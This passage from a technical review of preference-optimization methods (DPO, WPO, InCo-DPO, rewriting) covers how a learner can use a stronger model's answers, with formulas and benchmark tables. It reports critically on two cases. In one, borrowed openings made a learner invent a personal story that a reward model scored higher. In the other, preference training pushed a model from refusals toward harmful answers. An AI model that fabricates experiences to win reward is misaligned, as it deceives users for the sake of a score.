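The new weights leave the token-level gradient estimate unchanged only for accepted tokens, not in general as Li and colleagues infer. In the example, the method always accepts the first token and gives it a weight of 1, so the token contributes 0.5 instead of 0.6, the current learner's probability. The method accepts some bias in exchange for smaller fluctuations. Their proof shows that it tightens an upper limit on the error from using token ratios in place of whole-answer ratios. That limit grows exponentially with the sum of $|\log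 w_t|$ over the answer, and accepted tokens add nothing to the sum.

Adding the method to three reinforcement learning algorithms on Qwen3 models raised average maths scores by 1.1 to 6.4 points and scores on search tasks by 0.6 to 3.1, and increased training time by about 1%. Using it on a stronger model's answers would be harder, because it requires that model's token probabilities over the same vocabulary. The average acceptance rate at a position is also $1/M_t$, which is high for successive versions of one model because they are similar. Two different models can disagree so much that the method would accept few tokens.

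*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, by Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), questions whether on-policy sampling deserves all the credit for the success of DPO in rounds. Such training usually also involves a separate preference model, which labels the new answers. Their method, DP3O, fits a preference model to the offline pairs and uses its probabilities as soft labels for those same pairs. If the model gives the chosen answer a probability $\hat p$ of being better, the weight of the pair in the gradient changes from $1-\sigma(\beta(m-m_{\text{ref}}))$ to

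$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p-\sigma\big(\beta(m-m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where α sets how much of the original label remains. With α = 0 and $\hat p$ = 0.7, a pair starts with a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5. At β = 0.1, the weight reaches zero once the margin has grown by 8.5 nats, and then turns negative. With $\hat p$ = 0.95, the pair starts at 0.45 and keeps pushing until the margin has grown by 29 nats. WPO weights a pair by how familiar its text is, while DP3O weights it by how certain its label is. A developer could use both, since one scales the loss and the other changes its target.

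In a controlled test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the average win rate was 63.3% for DPO (0.9 hours of training), 68.0% for DP3O (1.6 hours) and 72.7% for three rounds of DPO with fresh answers (2.7 hours). DP3O's soft labels thus closed about half of the gap between the two DPO variants without new samples. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B, but the DPO scores came from another paper. The controlled test is therefore better evidence that part of the advantage usually credited to on-policy data comes from better labels.

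Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, do without importance ratios altogether. Their method, CBPO, returns to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which assigns every answer a definite probability. Taking logarithms gives a target for how far training should move that answer from the reference model, and the loss is the squared distance from the target:

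$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CBPO}}=\Big[\Delta(y)-\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log\hat Z(x)\Big)\Big]^2$$

This formula does not include the answer's source, but the source still matters indirectly because a model that supplies more of the answers has more influence on the total loss. The method needs a numerical reward for each answer instead of a preference between two. It must also estimate $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, for which Cheng and colleagues used 24 samples per problem.

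They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems, using its own answers and, for each problem, two correct solutions and one incorrect one from a 32-billion-parameter model. Its share of correct answers, averaged over four benchmarks and five seeds, was 44.6%, compared with 42.2% for the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

Very little of that gain came from the new target. CBPO was only 0.13 points ahead when trained on the same correct solutions and fresh answers from the learner. Adding the incorrect solutions brought another 0.33 points, training on the reference model's samples added 0.38, and keeping the learner's answers from earlier rounds added 1.49. The new target helped mainly by making more data usable, since it does not depend on the data's source.

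The target does not make a stronger model's answers much more probable, however. Suppose the reference model solves a problem in 25% of its attempts, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0. At β = 0.5, the target raises the log-probability of every correct answer by 1.05 nats, which lifts the success rate to 71%. Even with a tiny β, the rise stays below 1.39 nats, because all the probability is then on correct answers. A stronger model's solution that starts at −450 nats would end near −449. If none of the reference model's samples solves the problem, the solution's log-probability rises by $1/\beta$, or 10 nats at β = 0.1, which would still leave it at −440 nats.

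## When the learner cannot reach the stronger model's answers

A stronger model's answer can be unreachable in three senses. It may be improbable under the current learner, which further training could change. It may remain improbable even if training optimized the objective perfectly. Or it may be beyond the learner's capacity, so that no setting of the parameters would reliably produce answers of that kind.

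A developer can check whether the learner is unlikely to produce an answer by computing the answer's probability under the learner or by sampling from the learner. Because a language model gives almost every text some probability, Zhao and colleagues use a threshold. They count a step as available only if the learner reaches that point in an answer and takes the step there more often than some small frequency. An answer can fail this test because the learner never writes its opening, or because it writes the opening but not the next step. In the first case, the learner might finish the answer well if given the opening.

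Sampling gives only a loose upper bound on the learner's success rate. A learner that fails all 64 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

Zhao and colleagues regard offline preference training as mostly "policy reshaping", which shifts probability among behaviours the learner already has. In their view, supervised fine-tuning can also add new behaviours. This is their interpretation of the literature rather than a theorem, and how far DPO can change an answer's probability depends heavily on β.

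### What the objective allows

The best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. For a stronger model's answer $y_s$ and the learner's own answer $y_o$, this gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_s\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_o\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_o\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_s)-r(x,y_o)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the stronger model's answer has a log-probability 60 nats lower than the learner's own answer under the reference model, and its reward is higher by 2. At β = 0.1, the usual setting in SimpleMix, the optimum raises the stronger model's answer by 20 nats relative to the learner's, which leaves it 40 nats behind. At β = 0.01, the usual setting in WPO, the increase is 200 nats, which puts it 140 nats ahead. The two answers are equally likely at β ≈ 0.033.

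*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) states the same result in terms of raters. If a share α of raters prefers the stronger model's answer, the reward gap is $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, so a gap of 2 means that 88% of raters prefer it. At β = 0.1, the stronger model's answer in the example would overtake the learner's only if more than 99.75% of raters preferred it.

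Most datasets have a single label per pair, which DPO treats as if every rater agreed. The loss on such a pair keeps falling however large the margin between the two answers gets, so training can push the margin past the optimum for the true preferences. A smaller β lets the learner move further from the reference model, but it also loosens the restraint on every other answer, and it made results worse in speech synthesis.

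### Single answers and kinds of answer

The 60-nat example compares two exact texts, and the learner will probably never write either of them word for word. What matters to a user is whether it writes something equally good. Let $p$ be the total probability that the reference model gives to all answers of the better kind, and let $g$ be their reward advantage over the rest. Their total probability under the best policy is

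$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{g/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{g/\beta}}$$

With $g$ = 2 and β = 0.1, $p^*$ reaches one half when $p$ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A kind of answer that the reference model gives twice in a billion attempts would make up half of the best policy's output, though that policy may still leave one particular example of it 40 nats behind. The objective rarely rules out a kind of answer altogether. The harder problem is that the learner will never sample such a rare kind of answer, and the dataset contains only one or two examples of it.

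Length also distorts comparisons of log-probability between texts. At −0.5 nats per token, 120 extra tokens would account for the whole 60-nat gap. Chen and colleagues measured how often four preference-tuned models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in a dataset than to the rejected one. The models did so for 40–42% of pairs when scored by total log-probability, and for 53–54% when scored by average log-probability per token.

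Making the stronger model's answer more likely than the learner's own is also not a goal in itself. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, the share of correctly ranked pairs and the model's win rate rose together at first. As the model moved further from the reference model, its ranking kept improving but its win rate fell.

### How DPO stops early

If training raises the learner's margin on the same pair by 50 nats, from the reference margin of −60 to −10, the learner still prefers its own answer. At β = 0.1, however, the factor that weights the pair's gradient has dropped from 0.5 to σ(−5), or 0.007, so the pair has almost stopped contributing. At β = 0.01 the factor would still be 0.38.

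Chen and colleagues express this as a threshold on the loss. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability $c$ nats higher than the preferred one, the learner ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on it falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ or below. The loss on every pair starts at 0.69. With $c$ = 60, it must fall to 0.0025 at β = 0.1, but only to 0.44 at β = 0.01.

This also happened in training runs on a dataset of human preferences, using three models with three seeds each. When validation loss was lowest in the Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

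On another dataset, Chen and colleagues calculated that the optimal policy would rank 93–99% of pairs correctly at the median β. The real models' 40–42% was therefore due mostly to training that ended far from the optimal policy. The 93–99% estimate is generous because it treats unanimous votes as near certainty, which lets the optimal policy change an answer's probability by almost any amount.

Whether DPO stops too soon depends on the goal. With a reward gap of 2 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective has a gain of 20 nats, so the learner in the example, which has already gained 50, has overshot. Someone who wants the learner to make the better answer more likely than the worse one will still think DPO stops too soon, but their objection is really to the reference model's influence on this pair.

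Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, remove that influence where it points the wrong way. They replace a negative reference margin by zero and leave the others alone:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m-\max(0,m_{\text{ref}})\,]\big)$$

In the example, the factor after the 50-nat gain rises from 0.007 to σ(1), or 0.73. It also starts at almost 1 instead of 0.5, so distant pairs have more influence from the first update. The change could affect many pairs, because about 45% of those in UltraFeedback have a negative margin even under a reference model that has already had preference training.

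Yuan and colleagues compared their method with DPO on Llama-3-8B, using the same starting checkpoint and settings for both. The share of evaluation pairs that the learner ranked correctly rose from 55.9% to 60.4%, and their model won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with the DPO model.

Their main results look much larger, with an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but the full version used there also has a stronger reference model and a constant of 10 nats that raises the margin every pair has to reach. Its length-controlled win rates are below.

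| Learner | DPO | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 22.6% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 24.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9% | 49.5% |

The full version beat DPO by 8.9 points, averaged over raw and length-controlled win rates for the two Llama learners. Removing both additions reduced that lead by 4.2 points, so the change to the reference margin accounts for a little over half of the gain.

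Yuan and colleagues trained on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, so their results do not show what happens when a stronger model's answer is paired with the learner's own. They warn that when the reference model ranks a pair differently from its label because the label is wrong, their loss trains more strongly on the wrong label than DPO does.

### The claim that gradients vanish

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that, in models that read images, DPO can learn almost nothing from answers that the reference model would not write. *P$^2$-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this argument. Part of the argument is that if the reference model's probability of an answer tends to zero while the learner's does not, the KL divergence tends to infinity, so no policy that respects the KL penalty can give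 that answer.

That is true only in the limit. Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −450 nats under the reference model. Raising its probability to one in a million adds only about 0.0004 nats to the KL divergence, because the divergence is an average over all the learner's outputs. Raising it to one half adds about 224 nats, a penalty of 22 units of reward at β = 0.1 and 2.2 at β = 0.01. The penalty can outweigh the reward for giving the answer often, but it does not rule the answer out entirely.

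*P$^2$-DPO* claims that the gradient vanishes for answers the learner cannot reach. This is false at the start of training, when the learner is identical to the reference model and the gradient factor is 0.5 for every pair.

Yang and colleagues accept that starting value but argue that the factor falls close to zero after a single step, while the answer is still too improbable for the learner to sample. That is unlikely in one step at the small learning rates usual for DPO, but the argument has some merit over many steps. At β = 0.1, a gain of 50 nats reduces the factor to 0.007. Over a 300-token answer, that is 0.17 nats per token, so each token need only become 18% more likely. An answer that began at −450 nats would then be at −400, still too improbable for the learner to sample.

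In a run of one epoch, the learner sees each pair only once, so the factor can fall before a pair appears only if earlier pairs have already shifted the learner towards that kind of text. A consistent style in the stronger model's answers would cause this shift. The learner would pick up the style first, leaving little gradient for learning the substance.

### Likelihood displacement

The margin can grow while both answers become less likely, as the earlier single-pair example showed. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

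They found that the preferred answer can lose probability even when the model trains on one prompt with one-word answers. After a Llama-3-8B model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When a one-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability.

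A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model scores each word by a single feature, negativity, which is 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes", and that all three words start with a probability of one third. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the feature's weight in the direction of the difference between their values, 1 − 2 = −1, which favors less negative words. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.11 for "No", 0.04 for "Never" and 0.84 for "Yes". "No" is now more likely than "Never", which matches the label, but the model mostly answers "Yes".

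For longer answers, Razin and colleagues predict displacement from the model's internal vectors. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the vectors that the model computes along the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Their score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the chosen answer is more likely to lose probability. In an experiment on refusing unsafe requests, preference training cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

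The similarity between the two answers therefore matters more here than how far they are from the learner's own output. Two samples from the same model will often be more alike than two answers from different sources, so using on-policy data does not prevent the problem.

Displacement can also begin late in training. In a vision-language experiment in *ACPO* (2026), DPO first made the chosen answers more likely than under the reference model, but this gain declined markedly after step 1,000. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a general tendency for the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers to go to zero.

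*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to DPO not accounting for answers outside the pair. To fix this, the paper adds a term that conserves the pair's total probability.

For a distant pair, a developer should therefore record the log-probability of each answer separately. A 50-nat gain in the margin could mean that the stronger model's answer rose by 40 nats and the learner's fell by 10. It could also mean that the stronger model's answer fell by 10 nats and the learner's by 60, in which case the learner has become less likely to produce the answer it was supposed to learn.

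### When the model cannot represent the reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that the learner can set the probability of every answer independently. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the closest match to the true rewards among those that the model's probabilities can express. It measures closeness pair by pair, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. If no exact match exists, these frequencies affect which answer the model comes to prefer.

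In their example, a model with a single parameter θ gives three answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and the answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The second answer is best, so θ should be negative. But the first answer is also better than the third, and only a positive θ makes it more likely than the third. If comparisons between these two dominate the data, DPO raises the probability of the first answer, lowers that of the best one and reduces the average reward. This happens even with unlimited data, accurate preferences and a starting policy that gives every answer a probability of one third, so good coverage does not prevent it.

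The tipping point follows from the slope of the loss at θ = 0. With $n_{12}$, $n_{13}$ and $n_{23}$ as the numbers of comparisons, DPO moves the wrong way if

$$n_{13}>2\,n_{12}+1.65\,n_{23}$$

If the other two comparisons are equally common, this happens once comparisons of the first and third answers exceed about 65% of the data.

The example can represent a mixed dataset if the first and third answers are the learner's own and the second is a stronger model's. Then $n_{13}$ counts on-policy pairs and the others count cross-source pairs. In an equal mixture, ordinary DPO moves the learner towards the stronger model's answer, because it moves away only when more than 65% of pairs are on-policy. The WPO weights from the earlier example, about 0.90 for an on-policy pair and 0.48 for a cross-source one, lower that threshold to about 49%, so the learner moves slightly away from the stronger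 model's answer in the same mixture.

A model with one parameter exaggerates the danger, and Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis covers only policies that stay close to the reference model. The one-parameter model could produce the best answer almost every time if θ were very negative, but it cannot represent all three rewards at once. For a learner with this limit, both the mixing ratio and the weights affect what it learns.

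The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, gives every answer in the dataset an adjustable offset to absorb the part of its reward that the model cannot express. A penalty keeps the offsets from absorbing the part the model can express. Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, before preference training. Training on UltraFeedback raised the score to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

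### The capacity gap between teacher and student

Studies of distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher), have described a similar capacity problem. Several reported that small students learn less from a very strong teacher than from a moderately strong one. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated one of these comparisons and added the students' scores before distillation. In most configurations, distillation on maths problems had made the student worse whichever teacher it used, so the original comparison had largely measured which teacher did less harm.

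A further experiment used 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far better than the students. Each teacher's training set included every problem that teacher solved. When the teachers differed in size (14 and 72 billion parameters), distillation helped consistently on 11 of the tasks, and on eight of those the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning, a similar pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks. Where the two teachers' own scores were far apart, the higher-scoring teacher produced students at least as good as the other teacher's.

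Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the gap exists but seldom determines the outcome. Stronger teachers helped mainly because they solved more problems and so supplied more data, rather than because they reasoned better. The test sets were small, most results come from single runs, and the students learned by imitation rather than from preference pairs. Still, the experiments give little reason to avoid a teacher just because it is much stronger than the student.

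### Do mixing and weighting waste the signal?

The table shows what each method does with the pair from the earlier examples, in which the stronger model's answer starts 60 nats below the learner's own. For WPO, it assumes constant weights of 0.5 for the stronger model's answer and 0.95 for the learner's.

| Method | β = 0.1, first update | β = 0.1, after a 50-nat gain | β = 0.01, first update | β = 0.01, after a 50-nat gain |
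|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMix (ordinary DPO) | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| WPO | 0.24 | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| WPO, rejected answer's weight only | 0.48 | 0.006 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

WPO halves the pair's influence, but β affects it far more once the margin has grown. SimpleMix, at its usual β of 0.1, leaves the pair with about 1% of the weight of an on-policy pair that training has not yet affected, while WPO, at its usual 0.01, leaves it with about 40%. A developer who chooses SimpleMix to give the stronger model's answers full weight may therefore get less from them than one who chooses WPO.

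None of these methods teaches the learner how to reach the answer itself. DPO raises the probability of each token in the chosen answer given the tokens before it, and those earlier tokens also come from the stronger model. If the learner would begin differently, most of the training is on prefixes it never produces. A higher weight makes the learner better at continuing the stronger model's text, but not much more likely to start an answer that way.

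*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026), a study of distillation for AI agents, suggests that how histories are paired with next actions matters, as well as the overall share of on-policy data. In all three mixtures it tested, half of the preceding histories and half of the openings of the next action came from the student, but the mixtures paired them differently. Choosing the source of the history and the source of the opening independently worked best, and raised success rates by 0.5 to 3.3 points over the best single configuration.

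The learner may have had nothing to gain from a pair with a low weight or a vanishing gradient, so neither is enough to show that a method underuses the stronger model's answers. Showing that would take an experiment on prompts that the stronger model gets right and the learner nearly always gets wrong. The learner would have to still fail on similar new prompts after training with the method, but succeed on them after training on the same answers in another way, without getting worse elsewhere.

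Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, ran a test close to this one. They saved correct and incorrect answers that a teacher wrote during its own reinforcement learning, and used them to train five smaller models on maths. One version used DPO on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, with β = 0.1. Another used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers selected in the same way.

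DPO matched or beat supervised fine-tuning for most of the students. It failed for Gemma-2-2B, which stayed close to its original accuracy, and it did worse than supervised fine-tuning for LFM2.5-1.2B with one of the two maths teachers. These two students gave the chosen answers the lowest average log-probability. When Gemma first had supervised training on the teacher's easiest problems, its MATH500 score after DPO rose from 4.3% to 17.1%. Lack of capacity therefore cannot fully explain the original failure, because the model could learn something from the teacher's data that DPO alone did not teach it.

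The pattern depends on one or two students and a single training run for each configuration. Gemma also differs from the other students in ways besides the probability it gave to the answers. Both answers in every pair came from the teacher, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about cross-source pairs. Tiwari and colleagues also did not test WPO's weights.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its method, MixDPO, moves difficult pairs into supervised training instead of filtering them out. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, this worked better than adding a supervised term to the DPO loss. However, these pairs were difficult because their margins were small, and their answers were not necessarily far from the learner's own.

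Preference training on another model's answers can work better than supervised training on them. In the multilingual experiments of *CROCO*, DPO on the other model's pairs beat supervised fine-tuning on its answers, although that model was smaller than the learner.

The opposing view is that distant pairs are mostly noise and should be discounted. Much of the distance between two models' answers comes from wording and format. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's factual tasks, for example, most pairs differed only in style. WPO's higher win rates on chat benchmarks also suggest that developers lose little by discounting distant pairs. Chen and colleagues also found that when the learner ends up far from the reference model, it can rank the training pairs better while writing worse answers.

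This argument is strongest for open-ended chat, where an unusual answer often says the same thing in different words. It is weaker for maths and code, where an improbable step may be the one the learner is missing, and a weight based on probability discounts that step just as it discounts unfamiliar phrasing. WPO fell furthest behind DPO on school maths problems. This is consistent with the weights discounting useful corrections, but it is a single test, and Zhou and colleagues did not trace the drop to pairs containing GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

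## Making a stronger model's answers usable

Reweighting a pair changes how much it contributes to training, but not the text in it. If the learner would never begin an answer the way the stronger model does, a developer can instead replace that answer with a bridge answer, which combines work from both models. The developer can also train the learner to imitate the stronger model before DPO begins, or add a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

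### Letting the learner finish the answer

Wang and colleagues built InCo-DPO on the observation that answer quality sometimes matters more than familiarity. They trained a Mistral-7B model that had been through only supervised fine-tuning, and pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave it a much higher length-controlled win rate than pairs of its own answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, which had already had more post-training, did better with their own answers. This fits the two-stage account of Sun and colleagues. InCo-DPO tries to give the second kind of learner some of the stronger model's quality in four steps:

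1. Sample the first 2, 4 or 8 tokens of an answer from the stronger model.
2. Let the learner continue from that opening to the end of the answer, at a temperature of 0.6. Ordinary on-policy answers used 0.8.
3. Collect five such answers per prompt and score them with a reward model.
4. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and train with DPO or a similar loss.

The case for borrowing an opening rests partly on a correlation of 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found between the reward of a partial answer and that of the full one. They measured it on 100-token openings of Llama-3's own answers and counted any answer shorter than 100 tokens as its own opening, which raises the correlation. It is therefore weak evidence about four-token openings from another model. The rewards of the finished answers are better evidence. Gemma-2's answers averaged 0.147 on their own and 0.150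 with a borrowed four-token opening, while Qwen's complete answers averaged 0.151. Llama-3's average rose only from 0.144 to 0.146 with an eight-token opening.

The answers also stayed close to the learner's own writing, as measured by WPO's consistency weight, which is usually above 0.9 for on-policy answers and below 0.6 for off-policy ones. Gemma-2's answers with borrowed openings had a weight of 0.90. However, the weight averages over tokens, so even a very improbable opening would barely lower it.

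The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the learner's answers against those of an older GPT-4. For each prompt, the mixed data contain four answers from the learner and one from Qwen.

| Data and loss | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2, Arena-Hard |
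|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22.6 | 21.2 | 47.9 | 41.1 |
| Off-policy, DPO | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| On-policy, DPO | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Borrowed openings, DPO | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |
| Mixed, WPO | 36.1 | 16.4 | 72.3 | 59.8 |
| Borrowed openings, WPO | 37.4 | 26.7 | 73.1 | 63.7 |

With DPO, data with borrowed openings beat on-policy data by 2.5 to 4.0 points. Wang and colleagues highlight the Arena-Hard score of 60.8 as the state of the art for unmodified DPO on Gemma-2, and WPO raised it to 63.7. WPO did badly on Llama-3 with either kind of data, and Wang and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting was the cause.

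The gain persisted with different prompts and with a different stronger model. On Gemma-2, borrowed openings beat on-policy data by 5.0 points with prompts from Infinity-Preference and by 7.3 with prompts from HelpSteer2. With Athene-70B as the stronger model, borrowed openings gave a win rate of 70.1%, compared with 57.2% for complete answers.

Some of the advantage probably comes from tuning. Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates and opening lengths for InCo-DPO, but took the settings for the on-policy runs from another paper. The lower temperature may also have helped. At 0.8, the temperature used for the on-policy data, borrowed openings scored 70.6% on Gemma-2, and their lead over on-policy data fell from 3.5 points to 2.2. Differences this small are close to the benchmark's sampling error.

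As the openings got longer, the average reward rose quickly over the first ten tokens, slowly until about 50, and then fell, while the consistency weight fell throughout. Win rates were highest with openings of 2 to 10 tokens. Temperature involves a similar trade-off. A low temperature keeps the text familiar but makes the five candidates more alike, which narrows the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers.

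Whether DPO teaches the opening itself depends on how the pairs are built. Suppose both answers in a pair share an opening $p$ and continue with $c_w$ and $c_l$. The opening's log-probability then cancels from the margin:

$$m=\log\pi_\theta(c_w\mid x,p)-\log\pi_\theta(c_l\mid x,p)$$

When both answers in a pair share an opening borrowed from the stronger model, the pair teaches the learner how to continue that opening, but not how to produce it. If the learner improves on ordinary prompts, it must be applying what it learned from these continuations to answers it begins itself. Pairs with different openings can teach the opening directly if the better answer tends to have the better opening.

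One of the paper's examples shows how the method can fail. The prompt asked the model to describe a time it had a positive impact on someone's life. The learner replied that, as a language model, it has no personal experiences, and the reward model scored this reply 0.08. When given the opening "A few years ago", the learner invented a story about tutoring a girl called Sarah, which scored 0.23. The reward went up because the answer became less honest. Borrowed openings could similarly lead a learner to answer prompts it should refuse, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their training prompts do not cover safety.

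### Rewriting in the learner's own words

The stronger model can also supply a complete answer for the learner to restate. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving Gemma-2 the question, Qwen's answer and the question again, with instructions to write a better answer that does not mention Qwen's. The table compares the results on Gemma-2.

| Source of the answers | Average reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, WPO |
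|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4 | – |
| Continuation | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9 | 73.1 |
| Rewriting | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4 | 75.7 |
| Stronger model alone | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8 | – |

The rewritten answers matched Qwen's in reward, but training on them with DPO worked no better than training on Gemma-2's own answers. With WPO they gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 score in the paper, though continuation still scored higher on Arena-Hard (63.7 to 61.0). WPO's 7.3-point gain over DPO could come from weighting some pairs more than others or from gentler training.

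Rewriting loses more consistency than continuation because the learner samples the answer in a different context from the one used in training. In continuation, it samples each token from $\pi(y_t\mid x,p,y_{<t})$, where $p$ is the borrowed opening. Since $p$ stays in the answer, DPO evaluates the token in the same context. In rewriting, the learner samples from $\pi(y_t\mid x,r,y_{<t})$, where $r$ is the reference answer and its instructions, but DPO evaluates the token without $r$. A phrase anywhere in the answer may be likely given $r$ but unlikely without it.

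The method is also sensitive to the prompt's wording. The wording that worked for Gemma-2 did not work for Llama-3, and could lead to lower rewards than Llama-3's own answers got.

Rewriting may bring the text only slightly closer to the learner on hard problems. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied rewriting for supervised fine-tuning on about 48,000 maths problems. They first had the learner attempt each problem ten times and kept a correct answer if there was one. If all ten attempts failed, they showed the learner the reference solution and asked it to solve the problem "in your own way", again with ten attempts. If those failed too, they kept the reference solution in the training set.

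Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 28,752 problems alone and another 11,620 after reading the solution. On the first group, replacing the reference solutions with the learner's own raised the average log-probability from −184 to −83 nats. On the second group, rewriting the solutions raised it only from −281 to −259. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from −342 to −303 on the second group. These figures appear to be totals over whole answers, so even the small gains on the second group could come partly from shorter solutions.

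The rewrites helped anyway. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen with each token weighted by its probability under the learner, and its average accuracy was 36.6% with the original solutions. Accuracy rose to 38.4% with only the guided rewrites, 38.8% with only the learner's own solutions and 42.0% with both. Their filter checks whether the solution is correct, which in maths usually means checking the final answer, so a learner that was shown the answer could pass with faulty reasoning.

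In *ReAlign*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to revise the learner's answers, rather than prompting the learner to rewrite them. They trained this reviser, which started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to turn low-ranked answers from strong open models into higher-ranked ones. The reviser then improved several of the learner's answers to each prompt. The best and worst revisions formed a preference pair, and the learner's own best answer was added to the pair's prompt so that the learner practised revising its own work. The learner was trained on these pairs together with ordinary on-policy ones.

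The paper argues that because SimpleMix and WPO "treat the two sources independently", the stronger model's answers may remain out of the learner's reach and underused. All the learners in the comparison below, except possibly those in the on-policy row, first had supervised fine-tuning on good answers. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
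|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO | 16.0 | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| Off-policy DPO | 20.4 | 45.7 | 37.7 |
| SimpleMix | 20.1 | 45.7 | 33.6 |
| WPO on off-policy data | 21.7 | 49.8 | 39.2 |
| ReAlign with DPO | 25.4 | 50.2 | 44.0 |

SimpleMix did no better than off-policy DPO for any of these small learners, which is consistent with the claim. ReAlign beat WPO clearly in two cases and by only 0.4 points in the third. On Arena-Hard, however, on-policy DPO scored highest for Qwen2.5-3B, at 38.4% against ReAlign's 35.2%.

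ReAlign also adds an eight-billion-parameter reviser and a second pair for every prompt, so its lead does not establish that the other methods fell behind because they treated the sources separately. A fairer test would add the reviser's answers to SimpleMix as ordinary off-policy data. DPO gives on-policy and off-policy pairs the same weight at the first update, which casts doubt on the paper's proposed mechanism, that off-policy pairs dominate the gradient because their reference margins are large and negative (averaging −82 nats, compared with +8 for on-policy pairs).

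### Hints instead of answers

A stronger model can point out a mistake and leave all the writing to the learner. Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, used this approach to reduce hallucination in models that describe images:

1. The learner answers a question about an image.
2. An external model, such as GPT-4V, compares this answer with a reference answer and writes a short hint about the error.
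3. The learner answers again with the hint in its system prompt.
4. The second answer becomes the chosen one and the first the rejected one, and training presents both without the hint.

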